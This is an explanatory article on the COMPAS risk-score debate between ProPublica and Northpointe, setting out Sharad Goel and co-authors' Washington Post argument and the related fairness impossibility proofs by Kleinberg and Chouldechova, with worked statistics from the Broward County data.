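# Sharad Goel's position in the COMPAS debate with ProPublica

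## What did ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about?

Sharad Goel is a professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School and was previously on the faculty at Stanford. He applies computer science to questions such as criminal justice reform. On 17 October 2016, he, Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and Avi Feller argued in the Washington Post that ProPublica and Northpointe were each defending a reasonable standard of fairness in their public dispute about racial bias, and that the two standards conflict.

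The dispute began on 23 May 2016, when the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* reported that the scores were biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS (now trading as equivant), rejected this claim. Both sides used the same records from one Florida county and largely agreed on the basic counts, but they disagreed about which percentages to calculate from them.

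### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe's founders, the statistician Tim Brennan and the corrections official Dave Wells, built it for prisons, probation offices and similar agencies. It uses 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. None is about race, but some ask whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. The risk score uses only six inputs, according to equivant's 2018 statement *Official Response to Science Advances*; most of the other questions concern a person's needs. The company keeps the exact calculation secret.

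The score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high under the label "higher risk", which means a score of 5 or more.

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, had crowded jails. In 2008 the sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS to identify defendants who posed little enough risk to be released on bail before trial, as an alternative to building another jail. Nearly everyone arrested in the county then received a score soon after booking, and the judges who decided on release could see it. It is unclear how much the scores influenced them. Judge John Hurley, who oversaw most of the release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. It was also unclear how well COMPAS suited this use when the county adopted it. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification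 Instrument*, a study for the sheriff's office, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) found good support for COMPAS in general but apparently no empirical research validating it for predicting missed court dates or new arrests before trial.

### ProPublica's count

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters then matched these people by name and date of birth to county court records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 percent. They counted people as having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years of the score, the period named in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing.

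After ProPublica set aside people with too short a follow-up, 7,214 remained. These are the counts for the black and white defendants among them:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Every term in the debate is a fraction calculated from these numbers. The *base rate* is the share of a group that reoffends: 1,901 of 3,696 black defendants, or 51 percent, and 966 of 2,454 white defendants, or 39 percent. "Reoffends" here means "is arrested again", which is not the same thing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses re-arrest in these data as a stand-in for reoffending only with heavy qualification, because bias in the justice system affects both who enters the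 records and what the records contain.

The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled higher risk. It was 45 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled low risk. It was 28 percent for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48 percent for white defendants (461 of 966). A tool has *error rate balance* when both rates are equal across groups, which was clearly not true of COMPAS. The core of ProPublica's case was that COMPAS's mistakes tended to overstate the risk of black defendants and understate the risk of white defendants.

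The columns of the same table show how often defendants with each label reoffended. Of the 2,174 black defendants with a higher-risk label, 1,369 (63 percent) reoffended, as did 505 of the 854 white defendants with that label (59 percent). A tool has *predictive parity* when these shares are equal, and COMPAS came fairly close. *Calibration* is a finer-grained version that requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, so that a 7 means the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one.

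ProPublica's second piece of evidence was a regression on 6,172 defendants that estimated the odds of a higher-risk label from race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get the label. In absolute terms, the coefficients imply a chance of about 18 percent for the model's reference case (a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest) and about 26 percent for an otherwise identical black man. The regression does not identify the cause of the gap. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

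### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page technical report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Brennan. According to a summary in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the main charge was that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and that the evidence of bias disappears with the correct statistics. Northpointe considered the correct statistics to be the predictive values, which are the shares one gets by reading down the columns. A practical argument for this view is that an official deciding about a defendant knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The official can use the share of people with a given label who reoffend, but not the share of non-reoffenders who have that label, because nobody yet knows who will not reoffend.

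Northpointe did not deny that the error rates differed. It called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores have different distributions. White defendants in Broward bunched at the low end of the scale, while black defendants spread about evenly across it, so that 59 percent of black defendants and only 35 percent of white defendants scored 5 or more. Suppose that a score of 6 carries the same chance of re-arrest for everybody. Some people who score 6 will never be arrested again, and each of them is a false positive. A group with more 6s has more such people, and if its base rate is higher it also has fewer non-reoffenders to divide them by. Its false positive rate goes up on both counts, although no individual score is off. (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved general results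 of this kind later that year.)

Northpointe had support from outside the company. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation*, reanalysing ProPublica's data for 5,278 black and white defendants. They said that they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing, but worried that a faulty accusation would derail efforts to reduce imprisonment. They used the standard test for bias in educational and psychological testing, which checks whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group, and found that COMPAS scores roughly did. Among defendants rated low, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for those rated medium, and 73 and 75 percent for those rated high. Once their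 regression included the score, race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. The tool also ranked people about equally well within each race. A randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among black defendants.

They also objected, correctly, that ProPublica had relied on a weak result when it treated an interaction between race and score as real at p = 0.0578 in a sample of more than 10,000. Another objection was that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scale on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. That is a fair point about the scale, but Broward County was giving judges those scores before trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county's practice as to ProPublica's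 choice of sample.

Flores and colleagues also objected that COMPAS gives probabilities in three bands and that ProPublica had turned these into a yes-or-no prediction. But the disparity appears at either cutoff. Using ProPublica's grouping, Flores and colleagues found false positive rates of 42 percent for black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When they counted only the high band as a prediction of reoffending, the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent, so the gap was smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion.

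### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica responded before the end of July and stood by its findings. Northpointe's central claim was that a group with more re-arrests will have more people in the higher-risk category. ProPublica replied: "That is true, but not the whole story." Its objection concerned defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk. Judges use the scores to decide who goes home before trial and who gets a lenient sentence, so a wrong label can harm a defendant. In Broward, black defendants who did not reoffend were labeled higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased."

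I think of this as the real disagreement, and it is not a statistical one.

Both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whose uncertainty matters. A judge knows the defendant's risk label but not whether he will reoffend. The defendant may know that he won't reoffend, and wants to know how likely he is to be labeled high risk anyway.

ProPublica stated its own argument unclearly in places. One sentence of its reply wrongly gives 45 and 23 percent as the shares of *higher-risk* black and white defendants who were misclassified. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffending black and white defendants who were rated higher risk. Among higher-risk defendants, 37 percent of black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 percent of white defendants (349 of 854) were misclassified, so by that measure the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

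ProPublica made a similar mistake in its longer technical response, which used likelihood ratios. These divide the share of reoffenders who had a higher-risk label by the share of non-reoffenders who had one, which gives 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded that white defendants with the label were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with it. In its own table, 59 percent of white defendants with the label reoffended, compared with 63 percent of black defendants. The ratio measures how much the label raises the odds of reoffending above a group's overall odds, which were higher for black defendants in these data.

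### The error in the two-year data

For three years the participants argued over data that contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019) found it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these later defendants if they had no new arrest, but had kept them if they did. This added 998 reoffenders to the file, raising the total 44 percent above the correct figure of 2,253.

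Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The effect by race, from the tables in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, is as follows:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-risk defendants who did not reoffend | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
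| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

Correcting ProPublica's error does not change the false positive rates, because they involve only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the reoffenders it removes were labelled higher risk about as often as those who remain (62 percent against 63 percent). ProPublica's main finding is therefore almost unchanged.

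Northpointe's preferred figures worsen more. Slightly fewer than half of the white defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again, and the gap between the races on this measure widens from four points to six, so predictive parity holds a little less closely than it appeared to in 2016. Northpointe's explanation of the unequal errors depends on the difference in base rates, which remains about 13 points.

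Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem when they reanalysed the data. The uncorrected files are still in use. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (October 2026), for example, uses ProPublica's sample of 6,172 people, including 2,809 reoffenders.

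## What did Goel and his co-authors argue in the Washington Post?

Goel and his three co-authors took up the dispute in October 2016, before anyone had noticed the error in ProPublica's two-year data. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and Goel were at Stanford, and Feller was at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote for newspaper readers and used no algebra, but they gave a mathematical explanation for the unequal errors, as Northpointe had. They then asked what courts should do about them.

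### The reanalysis

In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's records for about 5,000 Broward defendants. COMPAS separated people by risk reasonably well: 22 percent of those with the lowest score reoffended, compared with 81 percent of those with the highest. Scores also meant nearly the same thing for both races. At a score of 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended. Northpointe had made this argument in defence of COMPAS, and the authors accepted it.

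They also reproduced ProPublica's main finding. Among people who did not reoffend, 42 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. (The authors called this "more than twice as likely", but the ratio is 1.9.)

Their percentages differ slightly from those in ProPublica's error tables:

| | Black, ProPublica | Black, Post article | White, ProPublica | White, Post article |
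|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 52% | 39% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 58% | 35% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 42% | 23% | 22% |

The reason is the sample. ProPublica's error tables cover 6,150 black and white defendants. For its regressions, ProPublica used a smaller sample that excludes, among others, people whose COMPAS score came more than 30 days before or after their arrest. That sample contains 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants, or 5,278 in total, the same number that Flores and colleagues had analysed. Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a software package that measures fairness, calculates the same statistics for this smaller group, and all six round to the figures in the Post article. Goel and his co-authors almost certainly used this sample.

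The data can't establish a match as close as the one reported at a score of 7. Only 113 white defendants in the smaller sample had that score, so the 60 percent figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Goel and his co-authors provide better evidence in their chart of all ten scores, where the lines for the two races stay close together. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an Elements of Data Science course notebook that repeats the analysis on ProPublica's larger file, shows the same pattern.

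*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the data error had inflated the reoffending rate at all ten scores, so the figures Goel and his co-authors gave (22, 60, 61 and 81 percent) are all too high. Their argument depends only on a difference in base rates, which remains after the correction.

### Why equal meaning produces unequal errors

The argument has two steps. Suppose that people in the low-risk category reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, and likewise people in the higher-risk category. If black defendants nevertheless reoffend more often overall, more of them must be in the higher-risk category, because the extra reoffending has nowhere else to come from. And if more of them are in that category, so are more of the black defendants who never reoffend. Their false positive rate is therefore higher. (The authors cited the more general proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan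 and Raghavan.)

A little algebra confirms both steps. Let *h* be the share of a group with the higher-risk label, and let *L* and *H* be the reoffending rates in the low and higher-risk categories. The base rate is an average of the two, weighted by how many people are in each:

base rate = *hH* + (1 − *h*)*L* = *L* + *h*(*H* − *L*)

If *L* and *H* are the same for both races and *H* is larger than *L*, the group with the higher base rate must have the larger *h*.

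For the second, count the people who do not reoffend. As a share of the whole group, (1 − *H*)*h* of them have the higher-risk label and (1 − *L*)(1 − *h*) have the low-risk label. So:

false positive rate = (1 − *H*)*h* / [(1 − *H*)*h* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *h*)]

The false positive rate rises with *h* because the ratio of wrongly labelled to correctly labelled non-reoffenders is (1 − *H*)/(1 − *L*) multiplied by *h*/(1 − *h*). The first factor is the same for both races, and the second grows with *h*. By the same reasoning, the false negative rate falls as *h* rises, which is why it was higher for white defendants.

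The formula can be tried on ProPublica's table, although this calculation is not in the Post article. Set *L* = 0.32 and *H* = 0.63 for both races, which is roughly how often black and white defendants taken together reoffended in each category. Then change only the share with the higher-risk label, using the actual 0.59 for black defendants and 0.35 for white defendants:

- Black: (0.37 × 0.59) / (0.37 × 0.59 + 0.68 × 0.41) = 0.218 / 0.497 = 44 percent
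- White: (0.37 × 0.35) / (0.37 × 0.35 + 0.68 × 0.65) = 0.130 / 0.572 = 23 percent

The observed rates were 45 and 23 percent. A label with exactly the same meaning for both races reproduces practically the whole gap.

This does not depend on race or crime. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the example of a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride. Suppose that a given stride implies the same chance of being too tall for men and women, and that the organisers turn away everyone above a certain stride. In Long's invented numbers, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go, and 40 of the 80 men. The rate is higher for men because more men have long strides and fewer are short enough, not because the stride measure overestimates men's height.

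COMPAS only roughly met the condition that black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffend at equal rates. Among defendants labeled higher risk in the sample of 5,278, 65 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. The gap was about the same size among those labeled low risk, as Flores and colleagues had found. The rates could still be nearly equal at each separate score, because each category covers a range of scores. Of the black defendants in the higher-risk category, 46 percent scored 8 or more, compared with 32 percent of the white defendants.

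This imperfection made the gap in error rates smaller. If *L* and *H* were exactly 0.32 and 0.63 for both races, COMPAS would have to label about 65 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants higher risk to match their base rates of 52 and 39 percent. The false positive rates would then be about 50 and 14 percent, a much wider gap than the real one.

The proof also assumes that, within each of the two categories, the groups reoffend at equal rates. A calibrated ten-point score does not guarantee this, because each category covers several scores. For example, a score might have three levels, at which 20, 50 and 80 percent of people reoffend whatever their group, with the upper two levels counted as higher risk. One group has 60 people at the bottom level, 30 in the middle and 10 at the top. Another has 60, 10 and 30. The second group has the higher base rate (41 percent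 against 35) but the lower false positive rate (19 percent against 26), because more of its higher-risk members reoffend. Long's general statement, that a calibrated predictor always gives the group with the higher base rate more false positives, is therefore too strong. Goel and his co-authors avoided this problem by stating their condition for the categories rather than for individual scores.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses this gap between scores and categories. It describes a procedure that converts existing risk assessments into calibrated scores and binary labels with equal error rates across groups, and uses the Broward data as one of its examples. The conflict remains, though. When base rates differ and some labels are wrong, equal error rates mean that a higher-risk label implies a different chance of reoffending in each group, so a judge who looked only at the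 label would still be misled.

### Equal treatment and money bail

After showing that the two standards conflict, Goel and his co-authors asked readers to imagine a court that closed the gap in error rates by systematically giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants. They called this "a violation of the fundamental tenet of equal treatment".

Elements of Data Science calculated the cutoffs that would give both races in Broward the error rates of defendants as a whole. The higher-risk label now starts just above a score of 4. That cutoff would have to fall to about 3.2 for white defendants and rise to about 5.1 for black defendants (the fractions come from interpolating between whole scores). Among those labelled higher risk, about 55 percent of white defendants would then face a new charge within two years, compared with 66 percent of black defendants. A white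 defendant with a score of 4 would be labelled higher risk, while a black defendant with a 5, who was more likely to reoffend, would be labelled low risk.

The Broward records contain a real example of a similar problem, involving sex instead of race. Elements of Data Science reports that COMPAS has about the same error rates for men and women but very different predictive values. By ProPublica's estimate, 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. A judge who read a woman's high score the same way as a man's would overestimate her risk. Equal error rates don't prevent that error, which supports Goel and his co-authors' reluctance to give up the requirement that a score mean the same thing for each group.

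Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that policymakers have an obligation to look for alternatives because COMPAS's errors fall more heavily on black defendants. Their example was money bail, a payment that many American courts require before releasing someone awaiting trial. They suggested that jurisdictions might end bail requirements altogether and use measures such as electronic monitoring instead, so that no one is jailed unnecessarily.

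This proposal leaves the false positive rates unchanged but reduces the harm of each false positive, since an unnecessary ankle monitor is less harmful than an unnecessary month in jail. It probably would not remove the disparity, because if scores decided who had to wear a monitor, black defendants who would not have reoffended would wear one more often than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Goel and his co-authors offered the idea as an example and did not estimate its effects on crime or missed court dates.

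### Why "COMPAS is fair" misreports the article

Philosophy Talk's *The Fairness Fixation*, which recommends the Post article, describes it as an argument that both sides' factual claims can be true, and that the two sides may disagree about which standard of fairness is relevant. That description is more accurate than saying the four researchers cleared COMPAS, since the article's headline ends "It's actually not that clear."

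Goel and his co-authors showed that unequal error rates alone cannot establish that something is wrong with a score. Even a score that meant the same thing for everyone would have produced such a gap in Broward. That weakens one argument for calling COMPAS biased, but it is not evidence that COMPAS is fair. Even Long, who goes much further and argues that equal false positive rates have no bearing on fairness, adds that this does not make the use of COMPAS fair.

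Goel and his three co-authors also gave two reasons why COMPAS might be biased in ways their analysis could not detect. One was that Northpointe had refused to disclose its formula. Anyone with the scores and the court records can check calibration, but calibration does not rule out discrimination. The four later explained why, with the legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). A designer could favour one group by ignoring the information that identifies its riskiest members, and the scores would still be calibrated.

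The other reason was that COMPAS predicts rearrest, which may be a biased measure of crime. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, a black person is more likely than a white person to be arrested for committing the same offence.

This second reservation affects what "the same score" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police arrest 80 percent of black reoffenders and 60 percent of white reoffenders, and that 48 percent of each group with a given score is arrested again. The score is calibrated for arrests, but 60 percent of the black defendants with that score committed a new crime, compared with 80 percent of the white defendants. The score would be treating black defendants as equal in risk to white defendants who were considerably more likely to reoffend, which is the kind of unequal treatment that Goel and his co-authors objected to. The algebra would still hold for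 arrests, but the moral argument for keeping scores calibrated would be much weaker. The Broward records cannot show how large this effect is, because they contain arrests and charges but not the offences that police never discovered.

Goel and his co-authors did not recommend that courts abandon risk scores, because human judges face the same limit. The formula for the false positive rate applies to their decisions too. A judge might sort defendants by instinct into a safer and a riskier group. If people in each group reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, and the base rates differ, the judge will also wrongly treat as risky a larger share of the black defendants who would not have reoffended. These errors would be harder to study, because the judge leaves no score from 1 to 10 that a reporter could request and compare with later arrests.

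## How does the argument relate to the proofs by Kleinberg and Chouldechova?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan posted their proof online in September 2016, and the Post article and Chouldechova's paper followed in October. Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, had hoped to reduce COMPAS's false positives without changing what a higher-risk label meant. In ProPublica's December 2016 article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, he recalled asking "can we fix it?" before the Broward data convinced him and his colleagues that the problem had no solution.

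The researchers describe one another's work as concurrent. In a footnote to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Chouldechova credited Kleinberg and colleagues with making the same observation independently. Chouldechova's 2017 revision added that the Post article had reached the same conclusion. Kleinberg and colleagues list both Chouldechova's paper and the Post article as concurrent with their own work. Corbett-Davies and colleagues already knew of the proof when they published the Post article. They contributed a version short enough for a newspaper, which also predicts which group will have more false positives, but the general theorem is not theirs.

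The three results are close relatives, but they start from different assumptions.

### Two lines that cross at perfect prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues consider scores that are probabilities, so that 0.6 stands for a 60 percent chance of reoffending. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
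- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

This form of calibration is a little stricter than the one in the COMPAS dispute, which only required each score to correspond to the same reoffending rate for both races. COMPAS scores that meet the looser requirement also meet the stricter one if each score is replaced with the reoffending rate observed among defendants who received it.

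For the proof, take a group of *N* people, of whom *m* reoffend. If ten of them have a score of 0.6, calibration means that six of the ten reoffend, and the ten scores also add up to six. The same holds at every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to *m*. Now let *x* be the average score of those who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Adding up the scores of the two sets of people gives the same total:

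(*N* − *m*)*x* + *my* = *m*

This equation describes a straight line in *x* and *y*. The line always passes through the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1, and its slope, −(*N* − *m*)/*m*, depends only on the base rate. Two groups with different base rates therefore have different lines, which cross only at that point. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*, so both must be at the crossing. There, everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the proof rules nothing out.

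In the Broward data, COMPAS is far from the point where the two groups' lines cross. Suppose each defendant's score is the share of people with the same race and COMPAS label who reoffended, which makes the scores calibrated by construction. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the average score is then 0.48 for Black defendants and 0.36 for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. Each group's two averages lie on that group's line, but they differ from the other group's averages, so both balance conditions fail.

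At any *x* above zero, the line for the group with the higher base rate has the higher *y*. That group must therefore have a higher average score than the other among people who reoffend, among people who do not, or both, but the theorem does not determine which.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated or whether the calculation uses race. Kleinberg and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for carriers must either misstate the risk for one sex, or give one sex a higher average risk than the other among healthy people or among carriers.

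Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved a version for conditions that hold only approximately. If all three hold to within a small relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or reoffenders' average score is at least 1 − *f*(ε), where *f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). With an error of 1 percent, *f* is about 0.105. Broward's base rates are 12 points apart and its reoffenders average about 0.5, so no score roughly as accurate as COMPAS could meet the conditions there even to within 1 percent. With an error of 5 percent, however, the base rates can be 32 points apart, so the bound no longer rules out anything in Broward. The averages themselves are better evidence that the conflict there is large, since 0.48 is about a third higher than 0.36.

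### Chouldechova's formula

Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with labels instead of average scores. Her formula uses four quantities for each group: the base rate (*p*), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend.

In a group of *n* people, *pn* reoffend, and the label correctly picks out *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. Another (1 − *p*)*n* do not reoffend, and the label wrongly picks out (1 − *p*)*n* × FPR of those. Among people with the label, the ratio of wrong to right is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So:

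(1 − *p*) × FPR / [*p*(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives her formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With ProPublica's counts, the three factors are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 966/1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 349/505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 505/966 = 0.523 |
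| Product (FPR) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The products match the observed rates of 45 and 23 percent because the formula is an identity. The formula is more useful for breaking down the gap between the two rates. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and that ratio is the product of three others: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the larger share of black reoffenders whom COMPAS labelled higher risk, and 0.85 from the label's slightly higher PPV for black defendants.

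If PPV is the same for both groups (predictive parity) and below 100 percent, the middle factor cancels, so groups with different base rates cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. But the formula does not determine which error rate differs or which group has more false positives. Chouldechova considered holding black defendants' PPV at the white level of 59 percent and lowering their false positive rate until it matched the white rate. The formula allows this only if the black false negative rate, the share of reoffenders COMPAS misses, rises to about 70 percent, compared with 48 percent for white defendants. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ and equalise both error rates.

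She also calculated how the gap could affect defendants' penalties. If defendants labeled low risk get a lighter penalty and those labeled higher risk get a heavier one, the average penalties for black and white defendants who do not reoffend differ by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the higher-risk label added a year in jail, then at Broward's rates, black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend.

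Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. In a regression on people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were about 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still about 1.7 times as high.

### What each result assumes

All three results need unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. Beyond that, they differ:

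| | Further assumption | What cannot be equal | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Every score is the true reoffending rate in both groups | The average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders, both at once | The group with the higher base rate has a higher average in at least one of the two comparisons |
| Chouldechova | The same share of each group's higher-risk defendants reoffends | False positive and false negative rates, both at once | Not determined |
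| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | The same share reoffends in the higher-risk category, and the same share in the low-risk category | Either error rate | The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives |

The condition in the Post article is the two-score case of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. If the low and higher-risk labels are replaced with their reoffending rates, *L* and *H*, the average score among people who do not reoffend is *L* + (*H* − *L*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If *L* and *H* are the same for both groups, these averages are equal exactly when the false positive rates are equal. The same reasoning works for false negatives. Having only two scores, with the same meaning for both groups, fixes the direction of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

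Goel and his co-authors made a stronger assumption than Chouldechova and reached a stronger conclusion. Predictive parity requires equal reoffending rates across groups only among people labelled higher risk, so her formula still allows various combinations of false positive and false negative rates. Requiring equal reoffending rates among people labelled low risk as well removes that freedom.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates

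None of the three results shows that a score calibrated at every level must have unequal error rates at a particular cutoff. The following invented example, which comes from none of the papers, shows that it need not. Two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and in both groups the false positive and false negative rates are exactly 20 percent:

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
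| Reoffend, labelled higher risk | 40 | 32 |
| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 10 | 8 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 10 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled low risk | 40 | 48 |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffend | 80% | 73% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffend | 20% | 14% |

If each person's score is the reoffending rate in the bottom two rows (0.8 or 0.2 in group one, and about 0.73 or 0.14 in group two), the scores are calibrated because they match the actual rates. A cutoff of 0.5 for both groups then reproduces the labels, with their equal error rates.

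Both proofs still hold. Among people labelled higher risk, 80 percent reoffend in group one and 73 percent in group two, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's formula requires. The average scores also differ between the groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires. They are 0.32 and 0.26 among people who do not reoffend, and 0.68 and 0.61 among those who do. The error rates are equal only because of where the cutoff is set. If it were 0.75, nobody in group two would be labelled higher risk, while the labels in group one would not change.

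*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* gives the general rule that a calibrated score can produce a given set of labels at a cutoff *c* if, in each group, at least a share *c* of the people labelled higher risk reoffend and less than a share *c* of the people labelled low risk do. These rates can differ between groups as long as each falls on the correct side of the cutoff.

This qualifies the claim in the Post article that it is "actually impossible" for a risk score to satisfy both standards. Goel and his co-authors used individual scores to introduce Northpointe's standard but based their argument on the two broad categories. The claim is correct for the categories, but too strong for individual scores combined with one cutoff. Chouldechova made a similar mistake in October 2016, when she wrote that calibration at every score implies equal PPV above a cutoff. She corrected this in her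 revision, noting that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity.

The conflict still holds for COMPAS as Broward County used it, because Northpointe's defence covered the labels as well as the scores. When error rates are equal, the label raises the odds of reoffending by the same factor in each group. Black defendants began with odds 1.63 times as high as white defendants, so their odds after the label would still be 1.63 times as high. If 59 percent of white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended, about 70 percent of black defendants with that label would have to reoffend. The actual figure was 63 percent. Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores to equalise the error rates, and ProPublica reported that the result had equal error rates but predictive values of 59 and 69 percent.

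Correcting the follow-up error makes the conflict slightly worse. With the base rates in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, the ratio of the starting odds rises from 1.63 to roughly 1.8.

The rebuilt COMPAS scores in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The procedure first finds error rates that both races can reach, then moves some defendants between scores at random, in proportions that keep every score accurate on average. The drawback is that two defendants of the same race with the same original score can end up with different new scores. The method also has a narrow margin in Broward. Its cutoff is a 54 percent chance of reoffending, and by the Elements of Data Science calculation, about 55 percent of white defendants labelled higher risk reoffend when error rates are equal. If that rate fell below 54 percent, no calibrated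 score could produce the labels.

### Giving up calibration

A fourth group, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), dropped calibration instead of error rate balance. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dated six days before the Post article, they proposed that a prediction should depend on a person's group only through the true outcome. They called this *equalized odds*, and for a yes-or-no label it is the same as error rate balance. Because they did not also require calibration, they could always satisfy equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, which they cite as concurrent work, shows why they had to drop one of the two conditions.

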